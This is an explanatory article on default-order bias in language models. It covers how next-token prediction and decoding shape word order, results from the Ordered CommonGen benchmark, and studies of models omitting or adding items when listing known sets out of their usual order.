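# Default-order bias in large language models: why outputs fall back on habitual orderings

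## How a language model decides what comes first

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, picking each piece by how likely it is to follow the text so far. When a model mentions several things and the prompt (the text a user gives it) doesn't ask for a particular order, it tends to use the order that is most common in written text, called its default order. This becomes a problem when the prompt asks for a different order and the model uses the default anyway, which is called default-order bias. Telling a model which order to use does change what it produces, often by a lot, but some outputs still follow the default order.

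Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) report an extreme case in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*. As part of a benchmark for such requests, they asked Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, to write a sentence using the words dock, dog, jump and water in a specified order. They tried every possible order. Under one wording of the prompt, the model produced the same sentence every time: "The dog jumped off the dock into the water."

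Four items can be put in 24 different orders. Any of the four can come first, any of the remaining three second, and either of the last two third, which leaves one for last: 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Mathematicians call each order a permutation and write the count as 4!. Five items have 120 permutations, six have 720 and ten have more than 3.6 million, so testing every order is practical only for small sets.

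The sentence about the dog has its elements in the order dog, jump, dock, water, so it satisfies exactly one of the 24 requests. It is a good sentence and contains all four words, so a reader would notice a wrong order only by comparing it with the request.

Even when the output uses a habitual order, the order in the prompt may still have affected the model, because of how a model produces a sentence from a prompt.

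### Tokens and the probability of a sentence

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In English a token is usually close to a whole word, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) reports a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries for Gemma2-2B and the larger models in its family.

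Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

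An ordinary language model can't move a token once it has produced it, and it has no separate step for putting elements in order. The order of a sentence results from many next-token choices, so early choices rule out many possible orders. For example, dock, dog, jump and water can appear in 24 orders. Once the output reads "The dog", only the six that begin with dog remain. After "jumped" there are two, and after "dock" there is one.

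To get the probability of a whole sentence, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. This is the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token of the output, w₂ is the second, and the bar means "given". Multiplying many numbers below one soon gives a tiny result, so in practice people add their logarithms instead. With natural logarithms, a log-probability of 0 means certainty, −1 means about 37% and −5 means about 0.7%. The sum over a piece of text is the logarithm of its output probability, so a sum closer to zero means the text is more probable.

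The same words in a different order get a different total log-probability, because each word's probability depends on the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin contrast "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" with the same words scrambled into "on guys all I of notice sidewalk three a sudden standing the". The grammatical version predictably scores higher, but two grammatical orders can also have very different totals. "Into the water off the dock jumped the dog" uses the same nine words as Gemma2-2B's sentence and reverses the order of its four elements. The log-probabilities below are invented, with each word counted as one token.

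| Usual order | Log-probability | Reverse order | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1.0 | Into | −5.0 |
| dog | −3.5 | the | −0.5 |
| jumped | −2.5 | water | −3.0 |
| off | −1.5 | off | −5.0 |
| the | −0.3 | the | −0.5 |
| dock | −2.0 | dock | −1.5 |
| into | −1.0 | jumped | −3.5 |
| the | −0.2 | the | −0.5 |
| water | −0.5 | dog | −1.0 |
| Total | −12.5 | Total | −20.5 |

A gap of 8 means that the usual order is e⁸ times as probable as the reversed one, or about 3,000 times. Nearly all of the gap (7.5 of the 8) comes from the opening word of the reversed sentence and the *off* in fourth place, the two points where its wording is rare in writing. *Dog* is more probable in the reversed sentence than in the usual one, because few words are likely to follow "off the dock jumped the".

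### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

Decoding is the step in which a rule picks a token from the model's probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token, so the same model and prompt produce exactly the same output. Sakai and colleagues used greedy decoding for Gemma2-2B.

That doesn't explain their result, though, because the four words stood in a different order in each of the 24 prompts. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so to produce the same sentence every time, the same token had to rank first at every step under all 24 prompts. Suppose that a request for water first raises the probability of opening with "Into" from 0.7% to 13%, while "The" stays at 37%. "Into" is now about twenty times as likely, but the output still opens with "The". The 24 identical sentences are therefore compatible with the requested order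 having a large effect on the model or none at all, and finding out which requires comparing the probabilities.

Greedy decoding maximizes the probability of the next token, which isn't the same as finding the most probable sentence, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. A likely first word can lead into a stretch where every continuation is unlikely. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the opening word without explicitly comparing the full sentences that could follow it.

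Everyday chatbots mostly sample the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, because greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, tends to produce bland and repetitive text. Aboulalaâ pictures a line one unit long, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. A dart lands at random on the line, and the token whose piece it hits comes next. The most probable token has the longest piece, but the dart can easily miss it.

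Temperature is a number T that changes the words' probabilities before the program samples one. The program divides every score by T before applying softmax. In the four-word example, *all* has a probability of 44% at T = 1, 59% at T = 0.5 and 95% at T = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At T = 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities of 27%, 26%, 24% and 23%.

Sampling at an ordinary temperature might well have broken up the run of identical sentences about the dog, but it's less clear that it would have helped the model follow the requests. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, and it carries no information about what the user asked for. Raising it shifts probability from the default order to all the others, which include the requested order but also 22 other wrong ones.

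### Where the probabilities come from

Nearly all of a model's training is pretraining on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The model's numerical parameters start random. At each position in a passage, the model predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the parameters to give the actual next word a higher probability in that context. The trained model therefore gives high probability to typical text, whether or not it is correct or what the user wanted.

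Gemma2-2B was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens using distillation. At each step, it learned to match a larger model's full set of next-token probabilities, whereas ordinary pretraining uses only the single token that came next. Distillation gives a small model more to learn from at each step. It also means that Gemma2-2B learned what is usual partly from the larger model's predictions.

After pretraining, a model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes after. It usually begins with example answers, where the model still learns to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, people or another model mark which of two responses is better, and training makes the better one more likely. Many recent models are also rewarded for correct final answers to problems in mathematics or logic. This kind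 of training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

Gemma2-2B had the first two. Its example answers came mostly from a larger model, and a separate reward model, built from preference data, scored its responses. The version that Sakai and colleagues tested had therefore already had a good deal of training in following instructions, so its 23 failures are not those of a model trained only to continue text.

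### What an instruction is to the model

A language model receives instructions as text. The software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and a few markers into a single sequence of tokens. In Gemma's format, one marker opens each turn, another closes it, and the words "user" and "model" show whose turn it is. The model computes probabilities for what comes next the same way it would after the first page of a novel.

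Jurafsky and Martin explain that answers are high-probability continuations of questions because the training text contains so many questions followed by answers. Post-training adds hundreds of thousands more examples, including instructions. An instruction therefore only changes the probabilities of possible continuations. A program that sorts a list takes the desired order as a setting and, unless it has a bug, can't return any other order. A language model has no such setting, and no part of it checks the finished sentence against the request. Post-training can make the words "in the specified order" influence the output more strongly, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow them.

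The 24 dock prompts used the same instruction word for word and differed only in the order of four space-separated words. For the output to be right, this small difference has to shift the probabilities enough to displace the usual opening, and again wherever the requested order departs from the usual one. Whether it does depends on how strong the model's bias toward the usual order is to begin with.

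### An output that should change and an answer that should not

Two nearly opposite faults in language models are both called order problems. One is default-order bias, as in the dock case, where the output should change with the requested order but doesn't.

The other fault is that a model changes its answer when the input is reordered, even though the meaning stays the same. For example, a puzzle might say that Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then ask who is the tallest. The answer is Anna whichever fact comes first. If a model answers "Anna" to one version and "Ben" to the other, the order of the facts is affecting its answer when it shouldn't. Researchers measure this with the flip rate, the share of questions for which the model's answer changes after such a reordering.

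The two are easy to confuse because researchers test both by shuffling part of a prompt and observing how the output changes. What counts as a failure depends on whether the prompt asks the model to follow the given order. The dock prompt does ask for this, so writing the same good sentence for all 24 orderings of its four words produces 23 errors. Without the phrase "in the specified order," Gemma2-2B's behavior would be acceptable, since the model would only have to use the four words.

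Default-order bias and sensitivity to input order could both come from a pull towards familiar arrangements. A model that tends to write things in the usual order may also handle them better when they arrive in that order. This is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. The distinction between the two also matters for fixing them, because training a model to ignore input order everywhere would make its answers to the puzzle about Anna more consistent but worsen the problem with the dog and the dock.

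## Asking for a sentence with its words in a given order

The sentence about the dog and the dock comes from Ordered CommonGen, a benchmark that Sakai and colleagues made by adding the phrase "in the specified order" to an older task, CommonGen. In CommonGen, a model receives three to five everyday words that often appear together in image captions, and writes a sensible sentence that uses all of them in any order.

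### When reordering was an improvement

In 2022 and 2023, researchers wanted models to get better at rearranging the given words. Zhao, Brahman and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Generative Commonsense Reasoning* that the list "pitcher, throw, ball, batter" is easier for a model to turn into a sentence than "batter, throw, ball, pitcher", because the first list already has the order of a natural sentence. They used two copies of BART, an early and much smaller language model. The first copy, trained on lists in random order, wrote a draft. A program then put the words in the order of the draft and gave them to the second copy, trained on lists whose order matched the target sentence. The second copy's sentences were closer to human-written ones than those of BART on its own.

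Zhao and colleagues then gave both copies every permutation of the test sets. For 61% of the permutations, the copy trained on random lists arranged the words in one particular order regardless of the input order. The copy trained on matching lists kept the order of the list in 94% of cases. Both copies started from the same pretrained model and neither received an instruction about order, so the difference came from the lists they trained on. When the lists are random, their order is unrelated to the order of words in the target sentence, so the model learns to disregard it. The effect also appeared in BART's attention weights, which set how strongly the model connects each word with the others. From the second layer on, these weights hardly changed with the order of the list.

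People rearrange the words as well. Zhang, Bollegala and Peng (2023), in *Learning to Predict Concept Ordering for Common Sense Generation*, compared the lists shown to human writers with the sentences they wrote. They used Kendall's tau, a number that is 1 when two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.328 for the lists that the writers saw and 0.327 for lists shuffled at random, so the order of the list had essentially no influence on what people wrote. (Random lists score above zero because Zhang and colleagues took the best match among several human sentences for each set.)

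BART-large, a bigger version of BART, received the same lists and produced sentences whose word order had a tau of 0.697 with the human ones. Its default order was therefore much closer to the order people chose than to a random one. When it received the words in the human order, its sentences overlapped more with the human ones, and its BLEU-4, a score for shared runs of up to four words, rose from 19.0 to 35.3.

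Reordering the list was not a fault, since nobody had asked the models to keep its order and the reordered sentences were better.

### How Ordered CommonGen works

Sakai and colleagues took 192 sets of four words from CommonGen's test data and put each set into all 24 orders, for a total of 4,608 lists. They combined each list with each of six templates to make 27,648 prompts. One template is "Write a sentence that includes all these words in the specified order." Another is a request for a sentence "about the following things", and the rest are variations on the same request.

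Every model answered each prompt twice, once with the phrase "in the specified order" and once without it. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so any difference between the two runs is the effect of the phrase. The 36 models produced almost two million sentences.

All the models had been post-trained. They ranged in size from Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Meta's Llama3.1-405B, with 405 billion. The proprietary models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5.

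A program reduced every word of the output to its dictionary form, so that "thrown" counts as *throw*, and checked whether the four words appeared in the requested order. For the list dog, catch, throw, frisbee, the sentence "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" passes.

### The scores on a small example

The scores are easier to follow with three words, which have only six orders. Suppose that a model receives the words boy, kick and ball in every order and writes these sentences:

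| Requested order | Output | All three words? | Requested order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy, kick, ball | The boy kicked the ball. | yes | yes |
| boy, ball, kick | The boy kicked the ball. | yes | no |
| kick, boy, ball | A boy kicked his ball. | yes | no |
| kick, ball, boy | A kick sent the ball to the boy. | yes | yes |
| ball, boy, kick | The ball hit the boy. | no | no |
| ball, kick, boy | The ball I kicked hit a boy. | yes | yes |

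Unordered coverage is the share of outputs that contain every requested word in any order, which here is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Ordered coverage is the share that contain every word in the requested order, which is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The Ordered Rate excludes the sentence with a missing word and is the share of the remaining sentences that have the right order, which is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

The Ordered Rate is simply ordered coverage divided by unordered coverage:

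Ordered Rate = ordered coverage ÷ unordered coverage = (3/6) ÷ (5/6) = 3/5

Llama3.1-405B's published Ordered Rate of 75.26% is its ordered coverage (74.44%) divided by its unordered coverage (98.91%).

The Diverse Rate is the number of different sentences divided by the number of sentences produced. The first two outputs in the table are identical, so the six outputs contain five different sentences, a Diverse Rate of 83%. If a model writes the same sentence for all 24 orders of a four-word set, its Diverse Rate for that set is 1/24, or about 4%.

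### What the phrase changes

All figures here are percentages, averaged over the six templates. Every column of numbers except the first comes from the run with the phrase.

| Model | Ordered coverage without the phrase | Ordered coverage | Unordered coverage | Ordered Rate | Diverse Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-405B | 19.0 | 74.4 | 98.9 | 75.3 | 98.3 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 19.5 | 66.8 | 97.3 | 68.7 | 94.7 |
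| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 53.3 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 86.5 |
| Phi3-mini | 46.8 | 49.5 | 79.9 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 15.5 | 41.2 | 95.7 | 43.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini-Flash | 18.8 | 33.3 | 91.8 | 36.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.7 | 30.8 | 53.8 | 57.3 | 96.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 23.2 | 23.7 | 80.1 | 29.6 | 82.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 19.6 | 19.7 | 77.4 | 25.4 | 98.8 |

The phrase greatly increased ordered coverage in the best models, from 19% to 74% for Llama3.1-405B and from 23% to 53% for GPT-4o. Ordered coverage rose in 29 of the 36 models, though by only a point or two in many of the smaller ones, and fell slightly in the other seven. The median model wrote a correct sentence for about 31% of the prompts.

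Even without the phrase, the order of the words in the prompt influences the output. A model that always wrote the same sentence for a set, using each word once, would match one list in 24, or about 4%. Every model did much better than that, from 15% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 47% for Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A good score with the phrase therefore isn't always a sign that a model followed the instruction. Phi3-mini comes close to GPT-4o in ordered coverage, but the phrase raised its score by less than three points, compared with thirty for GPT-4o.

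The Ordered Rate can also mislead, because it excludes sentences that leave out any of the required words. The tiny Qwen2-0.5B left out at least one word in nearly half of its sentences, yet it has a higher Ordered Rate than GPT-4o. GPT-4o scores far higher on ordered coverage, which counts those sentences as failures.

Model size affects the result but doesn't fully determine it. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the phrase adds less than one point for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 6 points for the 7-billion model and 25 for the 72-billion model. But Llama3.1-70B and Llama3.3-70B differ by 26 points despite being the same size, and Mistral-large did worse than the far smaller Mistral-7B.

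With the phrase, Gemma2-2B, the model behind the dock example, used all four words more often (its unordered coverage rose from 69% to 80%), but its ordered coverage barely rose. The dock example is unusual for Gemma2-2B, which wrote about 20 different sentences for the 24 orders of an average set (a Diverse Rate of 82.5%).

The models wrote less usual sentences when they had to use words in a given order. Sakai and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as text gets harder for a language model to predict. They calculated it using GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. Perplexity rose from 44 to 61 for Llama3.1-405B's sentences and from 51 to 58 for GPT-4o's. These modest increases don't show that the sentences got worse, since a good sentence in an unusual order is also harder to predict. The increase for GPT-3.5, from 80 to 236, is more worrying.

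The wording of the prompt also made a difference. Averaged over all models, ordered coverage with the phrase was 37% to 40% for the three templates that put the list before the instruction and 29% to 32% for the three that put it after. The two most similar templates, "Write a sentence that includes all these words" after the list and "Generate a sentence that includes all the following words" before it, were 11 points apart with the phrase and 9 points apart without it. Most of that gap therefore has nothing to do with the phrase, so it is not good evidence that models follow the instruction better when it comes last. Six templates are too few to tell what causes the gap.

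### Repeated sentences and wrong orders

Identical sentences for different orders are the most striking sign of default-order bias, and low ordered coverage is the more general one. The two are connected. Take one set of words and one template, and let N be the number of prompts, D the number of different sentences and C the number of correct ones. If a sentence uses each requested word once, its words have exactly one order, so it can be correct for only one prompt. Two correct outputs can then never be identical, and there are at least as many different sentences as correct ones:

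C ≤ D, and therefore C/N ≤ D/N

Ordered coverage is C/N and the Diverse Rate is D/N, so ordered coverage can't be higher than the Diverse Rate, either for a single set or averaged over all the sets. In the dock case, both are 1/24.

The limit can fail when a sentence repeats a word. "The boy kicked the ball and the ball hit the boy" contains boy, kick, ball in that order, but also kick, ball, boy. A program that accepts later appearances of a word would mark the sentence correct for both requests. Such repetition used to be common. Zhao and colleagues found at least one repeated word in 34% of the sentences from BART trained on random lists. Sakai and colleagues don't report this figure for their models.

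A model can have a high Diverse Rate and still get most of the orders wrong. Mixtral-8x7B had the highest Diverse Rate of all 36 models but got fewer than 20% of the orders right. It wrote a new sentence nearly every time, usually in a wrong order or with a word missing.

In fact, repeats explain only a minority of the failures. The number of failures is N − C, which splits into two parts:

N − C = (N − D) + (D − C)

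N − D is the number of extra copies of sentences that the model had already written for another order. D − C is the number of distinct sentences that were wrong for every prompt that produced them. In the example with the boy and the ball, one of the three failures was a copy. The other two were new sentences, one with the words in the wrong order and one with a word missing.

The published averages are enough to do the same for each model. The figures below are percentages of all outputs, calculated on the assumption that no sentence repeats a requested word.

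| Model | Failures | Lacking a word | Extra copies | New sentence with all words in a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-405B | 25.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | at least 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 3.3 | 13.5 | at least 29.9 |
| Gemini-Flash | 66.7 | 8.2 | 24.1 | at least 34.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | 76.3 | 19.9 | 17.6 | at least 38.9 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 69.2 | 46.2 | 3.4 | at least 19.5 |

The last column is a minimum because a copy that also lacks a word is counted in both of the previous columns. New sentences in a wrong order make up at least 89% of Llama3.1-405B's failures, 64% of GPT-4o's and just over half of Gemma2-2B's. Missing words are the main problem only for very weak models such as Qwen2-0.5B. Extra copies account for at most about 36% of a model's failures, with GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Flash having the highest share. Also counting the first appearance of each repeated sentence would raise these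 shares, but at most double them.

A new sentence can still have the default order, though. The Diverse Rate counts "A boy kicked his ball" and "The boy kicked the ball" as different sentences, but their words come in the same order. Sakai and colleagues don't report which orders the wrong sentences had, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the failures used the default order. The 61% that Zhao and colleagues measured for BART is more relevant here because it is based on a count of orders. A similar count for the newer models would require only their existing outputs.

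### Which orders are hard

Some orders are harder than others. Sakai and colleagues grouped the lists by their sequence of nouns and verbs and averaged the results over all models. The fairest comparisons are between different arrangements of the same words. Among lists of three nouns and one verb, ordered coverage was about 40% with the verb first or second, 37% with the verb third and 29% with the verb last. The drop for verb-last lists fits with a pull towards usual word order, since English sentences seldom name three things before the first verb.

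The results for lists of two nouns and two verbs are more puzzling. Verb, noun, verb, noun was the easiest pattern of all, at 47%. Noun, verb, noun, verb reached only 30%, although English statements usually begin with a noun. The hardest arrangement, with both nouns before both verbs, reached 27%. Commands such as "Throw the ball and catch the frisbee" follow the easiest pattern, which might explain its score, but there is no breakdown of the sentences the models used.

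With four verbs, models often failed to use all the words. Unordered coverage was 37% and ordered coverage 24%, the lowest for any pattern. But the Ordered Rate was the highest, at 64%. When models did fit all four verbs into a sentence, they seem to have often been able to put them in order too.

None of the requests was impossible. For each of the 4,608 ordered lists, at least one model produced a correct sentence with at least one of the templates. All 36 models managed 198 of the lists, and only ten lists had a single model that succeeded. But with 36 models and six templates, each list had 216 chances, so this doesn't mean that any one model is reliable. For 159 of the 192 word sets, at least one model handled all 24 orders. For the other 33 sets no model did, although there was always one that got at least 18 of the 24. (The paper's appendix states that no model could handle any order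 of those 33 sets, but its own charts contradict this.)

### An example that always works

The sentence "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick" contains the four required words in the given order, and the same pattern works for any other four words. Sakai and colleagues reran the whole test with this sentence in the prompt as an example answer, so a model could get a perfect score by copying the pattern.

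Llama3.1-405B improved from 74% to 88% and Llama3.3-70B from 67% to 76%. Four other models, including GPT-4o, gained between 0.4 and 3 points. The remaining 30 got worse, some of them badly. Mistral-7B fell from 41% to 22%. Gemma2-2B fell from 24% to 9%, and its Diverse Rate dropped from 82% to 58%.

For most models, unordered coverage also went up, so the example did have an effect. The models included all the words more often, but many wrote natural sentences in a natural order instead of using the pattern. Sakai and colleagues take this as evidence that habits from the training text outweighed the example. That is plausible, but a single odd example is a weak test. A model might treat "My favorite words are" as an unhelpful answer to improve on, and nothing in the prompt explained that the example showed how to keep the order. The experiment does show that a model can be given a trivially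 easy way to answer correctly and still not use it.

### Reasoning models

The biggest improvement came from OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Sakai and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o-mini, which they treat as its base model. They used only one of the six templates for this comparison.

| Model | Ordered coverage without the phrase | Ordered coverage with the phrase | Unordered coverage with the phrase |
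|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.7 | 43.3 | 87.7 |
| o1-mini | 14.3 | 84.7 | 99.1 |

o1-mini was less likely than GPT-4o-mini to keep the order of the list without the phrase, but about twice as likely with it. A user would want this behavior, since the model rearranged the words when it was free to and mostly kept them in order when asked. Still, about 15% of its sentences failed. The 84.7% isn't directly comparable with Llama3.1-405B's 74.4%, because the template in question had the highest average ordered coverage of the six.

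The result was much less impressive for a second pair, Qwen2-7B and Marco-o1, a reasoning model built on it. Marco-o1 had a higher Ordered Rate (42% against 38%) but slightly lower ordered coverage (33% against 34%). It left out words more often, and the Ordered Rate excludes sentences with missing words.

Writing out intermediate steps can help a lot, perhaps because a model can try an order before answering. We can't tell from two pairs of models how much of the improvement comes from the steps themselves, since o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini probably differ in other ways too. The larger o1 was too expensive to test in full, but Sakai and colleagues saw it get the order wrong in some cases.

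### How far the results go

To reduce computing costs, Sakai and colleagues ran the open models with 4-bit quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely than usual. They cite research that found little loss in performance from this, but it could affect some models more than others, and it makes comparisons with the proprietary models less exact. Quantization is unlikely to explain the main result, because GPT-4o and Gemini also failed and each model ran at the same precision with and without the phrase.

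The open models used greedy decoding and the proprietary models used a temperature of 0, so the results can't show how likely a model was to write the requested sentence when it wrote a different one.

All the prompts were in English, and every set had four words. English relies heavily on word order to show who does what to whom, so models might follow a requested order more easily in a language with freer word order. The words also describe everyday scenes, because CommonGen drew them from image captions. Dog, catch and frisbee have a familiar connection, and words without one might have a weaker default order. Nobody checked the sentences for sense or grammar, so a correct answer here means only that the right words appeared in the right order.

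There is also no human score. Sakai and colleagues argue that people can write a sentence for any order. In their example, the words were *number*, *wear*, *shirt*, *run*. Llama3.1-405B wrote about a large number on the back of a shirt and left out *wear*, while a person could write about a large number of people who wear a yellow shirt to run a marathon. People can almost certainly do this with enough time, but how often they would succeed across thousands of lists is unknown. The nearest figure, listed by Zhao and colleagues, is human coverage of 99.31% on the original CommonGen, where the order didn't matter.

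Finally, the test can't show at which stage of training the bias arises. That would require a comparison with base models, which have only been pretrained. Sakai and colleagues tried some in a pilot study, but the models didn't follow the instructions at all and often wrote nonsense, so their outputs weren't useful for comparison.

### Newer models

The 36 models date from 2024 or shortly before, and models have improved a great deal since. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Ordered CommonGen on 2026 models, so Llama3.1-405B's 74% should not be read as the current limit. Two recent benchmarks address similar questions with different tests.

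Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve rules that a program could check. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model on Ordered CommonGen, followed 46% of the individual rules, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed 80%. This is a large improvement in general instruction following, and at least some of it probably carries over to word order.

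One of the rules required alphabetical order. On average, the models followed it 91% of the time when it was the only rule and 44% of the time across prompts of all lengths. Newer models can thus usually keep an order, but they often fail when they have to meet other requirements too. Ordered CommonGen also combines requirements, because a model has to write a single sentence that makes sense and includes four given words in a given order. But alphabetical order is one of the most familiar orders, so Vasileva's result is weak evidence about orders that go against habit.

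The other benchmark, *ListQA* (2026), consists of questions whose answers are lists of facts. Order matters for 1,319 of them, and the prompt included an instruction to preserve it where the question required. On these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 55.5 to 43.1 when the marking took order into account, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 36.2 to 26.0. Some of this drop may not be due to default-order bias, since a model can have learned which items belong on a list without having learned their order. That explanation doesn't apply to Ordered CommonGen, where the prompt supplies the order.

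## Reciting a known list from the wrong starting point

In Ordered CommonGen, the prompt supplies the elements and the model only has to arrange them. When a model has to recall the elements itself, departing from the usual order can also make it leave some out. If asked for all 16 German states, Google's open model Gemma-3 12B will most likely list them all in alphabetical order, from Baden-Württemberg to Thuringia. But if its answer already begins with nine of the states in random order, it tends to leave out Bremen.

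*The Canonical Order Problem* (Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how completely models can list the members of 37 well-known sets, from the six Nobel Prize categories to the 267 popes. Each set was given a canonical order based on common usage, for instance on Wikipedia. Fifteen of the orders are chronological, ten are numerical, eight are alphabetical, and four follow some other convention.

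### Four ways to begin

Schrader and colleagues prompted the model for "a list of all" the members as bullet points, without mentioning order. They then wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, a technique called prefilling. The model continues from those words as if it had written them.

For the German states, the model had to complete a reply that began with no states, the first state in canonical order (Baden-Württemberg), a state from anywhere in the list (such as Saxony), or several states in shuffled order. People building a database are often in this position, knowing a few members of a set and wanting the others.

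Precision is the share of the listed elements that belong to the set. Recall is the share of the set that made it onto the list. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A list with every state except Bremen has a precision of 100%, a recall of 15/16 (94%) and an F1 of 97%. If the list also includes Prussia, precision and F1 both drop to 94%.

Schrader and colleagues report F1 scores, in percent, for four sizes of Gemma-3. Small sets have fewer than 15 members, regular sets have 15 to 50, and large sets have more than 50.

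| Model | Set size | No start | First element | One random element | Several shuffled elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | small | 56.9 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 42.2 |
| 1B | regular | 36.2 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| 1B | large | 36.3 | 36.4 | 24.6 | 13.0 |
| 4B | small | 78.7 | 84.7 | 77.5 | 69.1 |
| 4B | regular | 79.1 | 85.5 | 74.7 | 58.3 |
| 4B | large | 50.2 | 66.2 | 49.6 | 34.6 |
| 12B | small | 92.5 | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.7 |
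| 12B | regular | 89.7 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 73.9 |
| 12B | large | 80.9 | 82.6 | 72.8 | 48.2 |
| 27B | small | 86.4 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| 27B | regular | 88.4 | 89.9 | 87.7 | 77.9 |
| 27B | large | 85.1 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 57.5 |

Shuffled starts gave the lowest score in every row. Compared with starting from the first element, they lowered the 12B model's score by about 8 points on small sets, 14 on regular ones and 34 on large ones. Precision and recall appear only in a plot, without exact values, that also covers Llama models, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Shuffled starts also led to more omissions and wrong entries in this plot.

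A single random element lowered scores much less. The largest model, at 27B, scored only 1 to 2 points lower with a random element than with the first one, while the 4B model lost 7 to 17 points. One odd starting point may therefore have little effect on models much bigger than these.

It's less clear that supplying the first element is better than supplying nothing. The plot's caption says that supplying the first element always gives the best results, but in three of the table's 12 rows the models did better with no starting element. Formatting also complicates the comparison, because models given no starting element often wrote full sentences or added remarks in parentheses, which can prevent the scoring program from recognizing a correct element. For the 1B model on regular sets, even a random element raised F1 from 36.2 to 46.8, although it didn't improve the order. Comparing the first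 element with a random one avoids the formatting problem, because both show the model the format.

### How order helps a list stay complete

A familiar order makes it easier to keep track of which items have been listed. When an alphabetical list of German states has reached Brandenburg, Bremen comes next and everything earlier is done. People's memory seems to benefit in the same way. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) reports that, in a standard model of how people recall word lists, the best strategy is to start at the beginning and move forward, because this makes skipping a word less likely.

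If a list starts with Saxony and continues alphabetically, it reaches Thuringia with 12 states still missing. A model that always stopped at the end of the alphabet would, on average, name only about half of a set after a random start. The larger models score far higher, so they must usually go back for the earlier elements. Nine shuffled states are harder to continue from because the other seven are scattered through the alphabet, leaving no single place to resume the list.

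This explanation fits the scores, but the experiment can't isolate it. A shuffled start has more elements than Baden-Württemberg alone, and they are out of order with gaps between them. Schrader and colleagues didn't try the first nine states in alphabetical order, which would show whether a long start is harmful in itself. They also don't explain whether the elements they supplied count as found. Leaving out Bremen after a nine-state start gives a recall of 94% if they do, but 86% if only the seven remaining states count.

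The choice of sets also matters. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so shuffling them removes the easiest way to calculate the next one. A low score on the shuffled numbers may therefore be unrelated to how a model stores a list.

### Sorting the presidents

Some of the best evidence that models fall back on whole lists comes from a sorting test. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shuffled lists of US presidents to put in chronological order. They excluded Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms weren't consecutive, and any president whose first year in office the model hadn't given correctly when asked separately.

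GPT-4.1 did better at ordering all 43 presidents than at ordering a random 20. Not counting missing and extra names, its lists of 20 needed about six swaps on average to correct, and its lists of 43 almost none. It also left out names given in the prompt. More than half of its answers for lists of 25 or 30 lacked at least one president, most often an early one such as James K. Polk or Andrew Jackson.

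In 95% of the trials with 43 presidents, GPT-4.1 also added at least one president who wasn't in the prompt, and the only ones left to add were Cleveland and Trump. This fits very well with Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman's suspicion that the model reverts to the full list from its training, regardless of the limits in the request.

Here the prompt asked for the canonical order, and the difficulty was using it for only part of the list.

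Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort ordered lists of every length perfectly. In one published excerpt, Claude first wrote out the presidents' terms in office and marked the ones who weren't on the list it was given. It could go through the canonical list in its reasoning and choose from it before answering.

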